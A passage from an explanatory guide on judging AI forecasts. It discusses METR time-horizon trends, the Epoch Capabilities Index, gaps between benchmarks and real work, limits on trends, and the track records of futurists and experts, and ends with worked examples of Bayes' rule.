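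Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median at 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours.

Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

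The 12-hour figure alone wouldn't justify such a large change. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The slow trend would have put the horizon at about 7 hours by then, and the fast trend between 9 and 10. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its time horizon, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

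Cotra had better reasons than the 12-hour figure to doubt that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that she counted as longer than eight hours. Agents had also completed a few precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. And there were still ten months left in the year for agents to improve.

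Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks of work. Nobody can split one hour of debugging among ten people, but a year-long software project usually consists of many shorter jobs, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour jobs might manage projects of any length by dividing them up. She thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because splitting a project well requires someone who understands all of it.

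On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out on 3 September. Extending the trends from the three windows in the table to that date gives 14, 24 and 49 hours, so a working week of about 40 hours is closest to the fastest trend's 49. If the doubling continues at that pace, the horizon will be about 85 hours at the end of December. Cotra's January median now looks too low, while her guess of more than 100 hours could still prove right or wrong. The comparison is loose, though, because METR changed the tasks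 and "about a working week" is a round figure.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

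### The Epoch Capabilities Index

You can also check whether a trend appears in a different measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The log-odds of the model's score on the benchmark are α(C − D), so the model scores 50% when C equals D.

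A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Scores near 0% or 100% add little information because the curve is almost flat there. The method makes no assumption about time, yet the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line.

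Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. On the published scale, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch puts recent progress at 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news item *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. Both doubling times are close to METR's latest figure but not fully independent of it, because the five-point rule comes from METR's data.

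A single overall score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, a difference of about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. The software score is the better measure for a claim about programming.

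### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that all these charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published on AI's success at research tasks inside their own companies.

His argument has three parts, starting with the level of the time horizon. By his reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers' unclear or impossible tasks and for broken tools. The models' ECI scores imply 80% horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

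Exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap, which is only about seven doublings. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied, so the gap is widening.

Finally, Naam explains that benchmarks would overstate AI capabilities because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark, which favours neat problems over messy ones. METR has said much the same. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways METR acknowledges its tasks differ from real work: they are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalise mistakes. Naam thinks real data should now replace forecasts based on benchmarks.

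OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. We can draw a curve like METR's through these rates by treating each range as a single task length in the middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
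| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This rough calculation supports Naam on the length of AI's horizon inside OpenAI. The 50% horizon of about two hours is far below a working week, and the 80% horizon happens to match his. But the growth rate depends on which success rate we use. The 50% horizon doubled every five months, which isn't much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

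The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie well outside the range of the data in the table. If October's success rate on the shorter tasks had been 47% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 21 minutes. Impossible tasks also have a large effect, because if 15% of the tasks that staff set can't be done, a system has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam corrects for this and reports that his conclusions barely change, but the correction involves judgment.

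Some of the gap comes from how people measure human time. METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to a problem. An expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast, which Naam accepts. If the full factor of ten applies, AI on real work is behind the benchmarks by a factor of three or four, or about seven months at METR's latest pace.

OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If researchers now hand over harder four-hour tasks than they did in March, the true improvement is larger than the table shows. Naam's comparison has another source of error because it uses horizons he derived from ECI scores instead of ones METR measured.

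The type of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

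METR's November results show the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet the time horizon on tasks with checkable answers kept growing exponentially.

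Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job an AI can take over at work. His evidence that real-world progress is slow is weaker, since success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The lease-review claim is fairly close to a benchmark, because three lawyers can check the answers against a list of clauses. A planner judging a claim that AI will run a legal department should put much more weight on records from real offices, broken down by type of work.

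### Who has to argue that a trend will bend

When a trend has held for years, most people expect anyone who predicts a break to give a reason. This is sensible for short-term forecasts. In 1995, someone who said Moore's law was about to stop would have needed a good argument. But it would have been wrong to assume that the law would hold forever, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom.

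Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how the burden of proof shifts as a forecast extends a trend further. At the long-run pace, METR's horizon doubled about 13 times between 2019 and late 2025. If we treat each doubling as a trial that could have failed, the chance that the next two also arrive on schedule is 14/16, or 88%. The chance that the next nine do, which would take the horizon from 320 minutes to more than a working year, is 14/23, or 61%. The rule uses no information about AI, and the doublings were not really independent trials. Still, it shows that a forecaster needs to explain what will sustain the trend when predicting nine more doublings, and what will stop it when predicting a failure within two.

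A reason to expect a trend to fail is useful if it includes a cause, a date and something we could observe. The argument about reinforcement learning has all three, since it implies a longer doubling time in 2026 or 2027, while "exponentials always end" has none. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between 88.6 and 130.8 days. Because the tasks changed, this figure doesn't yet confirm or refute the argument.

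Money is one possible limit. If training computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year and hardware delivers 40% more computation per dollar each year, the cost of the largest training run grows about 2.6-fold a year. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 billion in five years, which few companies could pay, and $740 billion in seven, which perhaps none could.

Using the models costs money too. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. If that amount kept growing 62% a month, it would pass $40,000 a day by April 2027 and $700,000 by October 2027, so at least this trend must slow soon.

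An AI can also be capable of a job and still cost more than a person. METR tested this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt and calculated the budget at which human work became the better value. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Newer models may do better, and METR considers the $2,500 figure very uncertain.

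Electricity is a physical limit. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, would draw 32 gigawatts after five doublings. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so planners can often use construction plans and grid applications to foresee this kind of limit.

Reaching a limit on computation would probably slow progress without stopping it. If algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year while growth in computation falls from 3.6-fold to 1.4-fold, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 10.8-fold. If the time horizon depends only on effective compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 6. The doubling time could lengthen further, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms.

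The trend could also bend upwards if AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Anthropic removed most of the evidence for the 80% from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. Naam mentions another analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

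In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, looking only at public models, one can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models that Anthropic has not released. A planner who relies on public scores may therefore learn of an acceleration months late.

Faster research need not lead to runaway growth. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the effect of AI on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. In the simplest version of this loop, each unit of progress now brings another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which bring another 0.01 to 0.04, and so on. These gains shrink at each step and add a total of 11% to 25% to the original progress. If the effect were strong enough to sustain itself,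 each unit would bring another whole unit and the gains would not shrink.

Naam published this calculation before METR's study, which suggests a stronger effect. Both could still be right, because AI might double the speed of research for a while even as each new improvement becomes harder to find. If Naam is right, keeping the present pace will take more and more money and computation. When spending slows, the doubling time should lengthen if Naam is right, but keep shrinking if the loop can sustain itself.

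## Judging the source by record, conditions and incentives

Even when a planner extends a trend carefully, someone has to judge whether it will last and how well the measure matches real work. Most planners can't judge this themselves, so they have to rely on AI researchers, forecasters or heads of AI companies, who disagree with one another.

A famous name is a poor reason to choose a forecast. People who admire someone's skill in one field tend to trust that person in others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend judging a non-expert's forecast without knowing who made it. A reader who already knows can imagine that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and see whether it still seems as likely. Experts deserve a little more leeway because years of work may have taught them things they can't fully explain,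 though how much more depends on what they are forecasting.

### When expert judgment deserves trust

The psychologist James Shanteau found that the quality of experts' judgment depends mainly on the kind of task. Experts do well when the task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. They do badly on one-off problems with little feedback. A weather forecaster learns every evening whether her morning forecast was right, but someone who predicted in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 still doesn't know how accurate that prediction was.

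Five of Shanteau's conditions show how much easier it is to forecast a benchmark score than a date for human-level AI.

| Condition for good judgment | Next year's score on an AI benchmark | The year human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Experts get feedback | Within a year | Perhaps not for decades |
| The task repeats | Yes, with each new model | No |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Only with assumptions that nobody can test yet |
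| Objective analysis is possible | Mostly, from past scores | Hardly |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and colleagues think forecasts of AI dates clearly meet only one condition on the full list, the tolerance for errors. But experts can improve their conditions by splitting the question into parts. They can also design a simple model and use it to make the forecast, which often works better than asking them for the answer. A planner judging the lease-review claim will therefore learn more by asking an expert how many risky clauses today's systems miss, and how fast that number is falling, than by asking her for a date.

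The dates that experts have published are as unreliable as these conditions suggest. In the 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012, which often put human-level AI about twenty years away, experts disagreed with one another almost as much as non-experts did. Excluding dates after 2100, the spread of dates (standard deviation) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The dates didn't converge over the decades, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Contrary to popular suspicion, forecasters did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death.

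This is good evidence that knowing about AI did not help people predict when it would arrive. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts for next year, on which experts get feedback.

### Grading the futurists

A record of past forecasts is a more objective guide than a reputation, but someone has to grade the forecasts. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes a study he commissioned from Arb Research on the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for being right about the future. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for technology predictions, and Karnofsky counted those about events at least 30 years ahead.

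| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Predictions counted as "difficult" if they went beyond the trends of their time or were unusually detailed. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad.

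These percentages leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous. Asimov had 14 of those, so his share could range from 35% to 56% depending on how a grader treats them.

Ray Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. Published scores for one list of them range from 7% to 86%. Kurzweil has claimed the high figure, which gives full credit for predictions that came true a year or two late. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess his predictions and found them surprisingly good, but thought his own assessment was very inaccurate. According to Karnofsky, graders rated about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

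Graders also reach harsher or kinder verdicts on futurists depending on whom they choose to grade. Many professional futurists apply one big idea to everything, and they often score below 10%. Karnofsky deliberately chose people who weren't professional futurists. He also asks an easier question, whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future.

A forecaster's accuracy should be judged separately from their confidence. A study of *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, judged about 45% of them accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thinks the two men were 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts and therefore grossly overconfident. At 90% confidence, their average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.45. If they had given each forecast a 45% chance, it would have been about 0.25.

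A forecaster who picks unusual developments out of thousands of possible ones, and is right about 45% of them, gives planners useful information, even with a Brier score of 0.25, which is what someone would get by giving every yes-or-no question a 50% chance. If the forecaster is overconfident, planners can lower the stated probabilities, as long as the forecasts contain some information.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

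Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

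| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, so the experts were only less wrong.

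The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The tournament therefore gives no reason to think superforecasters underestimate technological progress in general.

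Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving measures or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Before relying on a panel, a planner should compare its forecast with a trend line and ask why they differ.

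Feedback seems to have helped the forecasters who knew the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the experiment's second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

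Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel show a similar pattern. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

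That looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared the groups over a longer list of measures (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

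FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is his clearest example. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July.

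Todd can explain much of his own error. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated small rises in very low benchmark scores as trivial, a mistake the log-odds scale would have prevented. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were better.

People who already expected fast progress got most benchmarks about right in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts at the start of the year for the end of it. They were mostly early in their careers and recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

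| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

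Their largest misses were about money and public opinion, where they had less data to extrapolate from. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, which was still far too low.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected such machines later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter, so an excellent forecaster of benchmarks isn't necessarily a good guide to AGI.

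### AI company leaders

Todd says that a planner who assumed that what AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months "would have done pretty well". This rule is easy to use and allows for the leaders' optimism without dismissing their claims. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code fits the rule at best for Anthropic's own code, where AI's share had passed 80% after 14 months.

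The upper limit of eighteen months may be too low, because Todd reviewed only eighteen months of progress. A promise that takes four years to fulfil would still have been open when his review ended. We also don't know how to apply the rule to longer promises. If the same threefold limit holds, "two years" could mean up to six, but he hasn't tested that.

In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future*, Greenberg and M. collected 43 of Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed. Only 7 (16%) came true on time, including 2 of 17 about Tesla and cars and 2 of 10 about SpaceX. Musk has written that he aims for dates he has a 50% chance of meeting, so he was overconfident by his own standard. Journalists may have reported his failures more than his successes, which would make his record look worse than it is. Only one of the 43 predictions was about AI, so this is better evidence about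 Musk than about the AI industry.

AI Forecast Ledger, the website that grades prominent claims, reports a much worse record than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of the 11 forecasts it tracks and judged only one correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The failures included Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

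Five cases are too few to prove much, since a group of forecasters who were right half the time would do this badly or worse in about 19% of such samples. The site also collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, and sometimes grades a capability claim by its impact, as it did with Hinton's. But Todd's favourable review is biased too, because many of its questions are based on benchmarks, and AI companies work hard to improve benchmark scores. A leader can predict a test result almost correctly and still be years too early in predicting changes to the workforce.

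### AI 2027 and the sceptics' scorecard

*AI 2027* presents a scenario specific enough to grade. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare the speed of progress on each measure with the speed in the scenario, where 100% means on schedule. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%. Progress that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

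Individual results varied widely around the average. The story predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace on the incorrect graph the group had published.

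February's figure also depends on the averaging method. It rises from about 65% to 75% if each prediction is counted separately instead of being grouped by category first. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so a critic can try another method.

If everything continued at 65% of the story's pace, its rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. The authors expect it even later because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow. A good score for 2025 is also weak evidence about superintelligence, since the early part of the story mostly extends trends that were already measurable. Todd still counts the story among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and notes that its authors presented it as the single most likely path. Their median dates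 were later, so some delay was to be expected.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts many claims of rapid progress, has kept a comparable record for longer. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. In many of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. A forecast such as "not before 2030" is more useful from a sceptic than "that's just hype", because it can be proved wrong.

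### How much these records can tell us

Most of the evidence on AI forecasts covers one short period in which progress sped up. Anyone who had expected the slower trend to return would have forecast too little progress on mathematics, programming and time horizons, so twenty such errors could all come from one mistaken assumption.

A standard formula gives a rough estimate of how many independent questions a set of related questions is worth. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together, the questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two. One surprising year can therefore make a whole group of forecasters look much better or worse than they are.

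For a benchmark forecast covering the next year or two, the evidence still justifies moving a superforecaster's low estimate towards the measured trend. It doesn't justify going far beyond the trend, because the 421 forecasters' estimates for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The record gives no reason to raise forecasts of effects on jobs and growth. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on national output or employment by now, and he finds that they were right.

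Forecasters also change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Someone who adds a correction for last year's underestimates may be correcting a mistake that the forecasters have already fixed. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030 and will be a better test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

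### Errors that a record can hide

A track record is least useful for very rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know them all. F reports them exactly. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high.

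G's scores hardly differ from F's, although we would expect them to. We would need about a trillion forecasts from each of them to have a 95% chance of seeing F ahead on the Brier score, and about a hundred million on the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

Publishing q when the true probability is p adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. G makes an error only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, where it adds 0.01²/3 on average, or about 0.00003. Averaged over all his forecasts, the increase is about 0.0000003 per forecast. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.2, so such a small difference shows only over an enormous number of forecasts.

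We can check a forecaster much faster by looking only at events they gave a 1% chance. Suppose none of 300 unrelated events like this happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we would have good reason to suspect an overestimate. We could do this for rare events that recur, such as a particular kind of industrial accident, but not for human extinction, so the objection holds where Narayanan and Kapoor most want to apply it.

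They also argue that scoring encourages high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose the top of her range. But honest uncertainty can also produce a high estimate. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her best estimate is about 0.5%, whatever the scoring rule.

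In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts had been more accurate on AI benchmarks, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. A planner choosing between the two estimates will therefore have to compare the arguments for them rather than rely on the forecasters' accuracy scores.

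### Discounting for financial interest

The head of an AI company who predicts a breakthrough may believe it, but also gains if investors do. A critic who makes a living from doubting AI has an incentive too. We can account for these incentives by asking how likely the person would be to make the same claim if it were false.

Suppose company leaders announce a product "within a year" for 90% of the products that will be ready by then and for 60% of those that won't. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely for a product that will be ready as for one that won't. If a planner thought beforehand that the chance was 20%, the announcement raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. The same forecast from an independent tester, who makes it for 60% of the products that will be ready and 10% of the others, would raise the planner's 20% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but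 they show why a leader's announcement justifies a small increase in the planner's estimate rather than dismissal.

A long enough record can replace guesses about how far to trust a source. If a forecaster's "50%" predictions have come true 16% of the time, as Musk's have, a planner can start from 16% for the next "50%" prediction of the same kind. She shouldn't then subtract more for the forecaster's financial interest, because its effect is already in the record.

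We should also trust an interested party's claim less when outsiders can't check it. An outside organisation can rerun a benchmark, and once it has, the developer's motives matter little. We should be more sceptical of a company's figure for how much AI speeds up its own staff, because outsiders usually can't check it, and most sceptical of a date with no supporting evidence. Admissions that hurt the speaker should carry more weight. If the head of a company tells investors that a product is a year late, it is probably at least a year late.

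Forecasts can be biased by who chooses to make them, as well as by money. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. A survey of either group will overrepresent people who already held those views, and surveying more members of the same group doesn't remove this bias.

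### Experts who copy one another

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same source, because that source counts only once, however many of them cite it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts and written reasons from 277 experts. Many of those who gave high forecasts for AI helping to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem cited the same remark by the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. Most of those with low forecasts ignored the remark or dismissed statements by companies.

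Averaging forecasts shrinks the errors that people make separately but not the ones they share. Suppose each forecaster's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points for individual reasons, and by another 10 because everyone has read the same news. With 100 forecasters, the separate errors shrink to 20/√100, or 2 points, but the shared error stays at 10. The average is then typically off by √(2² + 10²), or 10.2 points. Asking 10,000 people would only reduce that to about 10.

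A planner should ask each expert for her forecast and her reasons, and trace each reason to its source. Experts who rely on the same benchmark, company statement or earlier survey belong in one group, and the number of groups is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of experts. A small group that has examined its source closely may deserve more weight than a large one that has only repeated it.

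Published forecasts can also cause later ones to agree with them. For questions that won't resolve for decades, organisers sometimes reward participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked well in some tests, including one on the effects of Covid policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that participants in a new tournament could repeat the median from the last one, since they know everyone else has seen it too. A planner who runs her own panel can reduce this problem by collecting everyone's estimates and reasons before showing them anyone else's.

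## Combining the evidence into a probability: three worked cases

By this point a planner has a base rate, a trend, and judgments of how well grounded the forecast is and how reliable its source is. She can use Bayes' rule to combine them into one probability.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

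The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the base rate for a claim is 4%, and the company behind it then shows a working demonstration. At this stage, 50% of claims that come true have such a demonstration, compared with 10% of claims that don't come true, so the ratio is 5. A probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, or 0.042. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 0.208, which converts back to a probability of 0.208/1.208, or about 17%.

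We can check this by counting. Of 1,000 such claims, 40 are true and 960 are false. Twenty of the true ones and 96 of the false ones have a demonstration, so 20 of the 116 claims with demonstrations, or 17%, are true. People who expect a much higher answer have usually forgotten how many of the original claims were false.

| Probability before | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
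|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 4% | 8% | 17% | 45% | 81% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% | 96% |

Missing evidence also changes the probability. Suppose 80% of the products that arrive on time have passed a public test by this stage, compared with 40% of the others. If this product has not passed one, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or a third, and the probability falls from 17% to between 6% and 7%.

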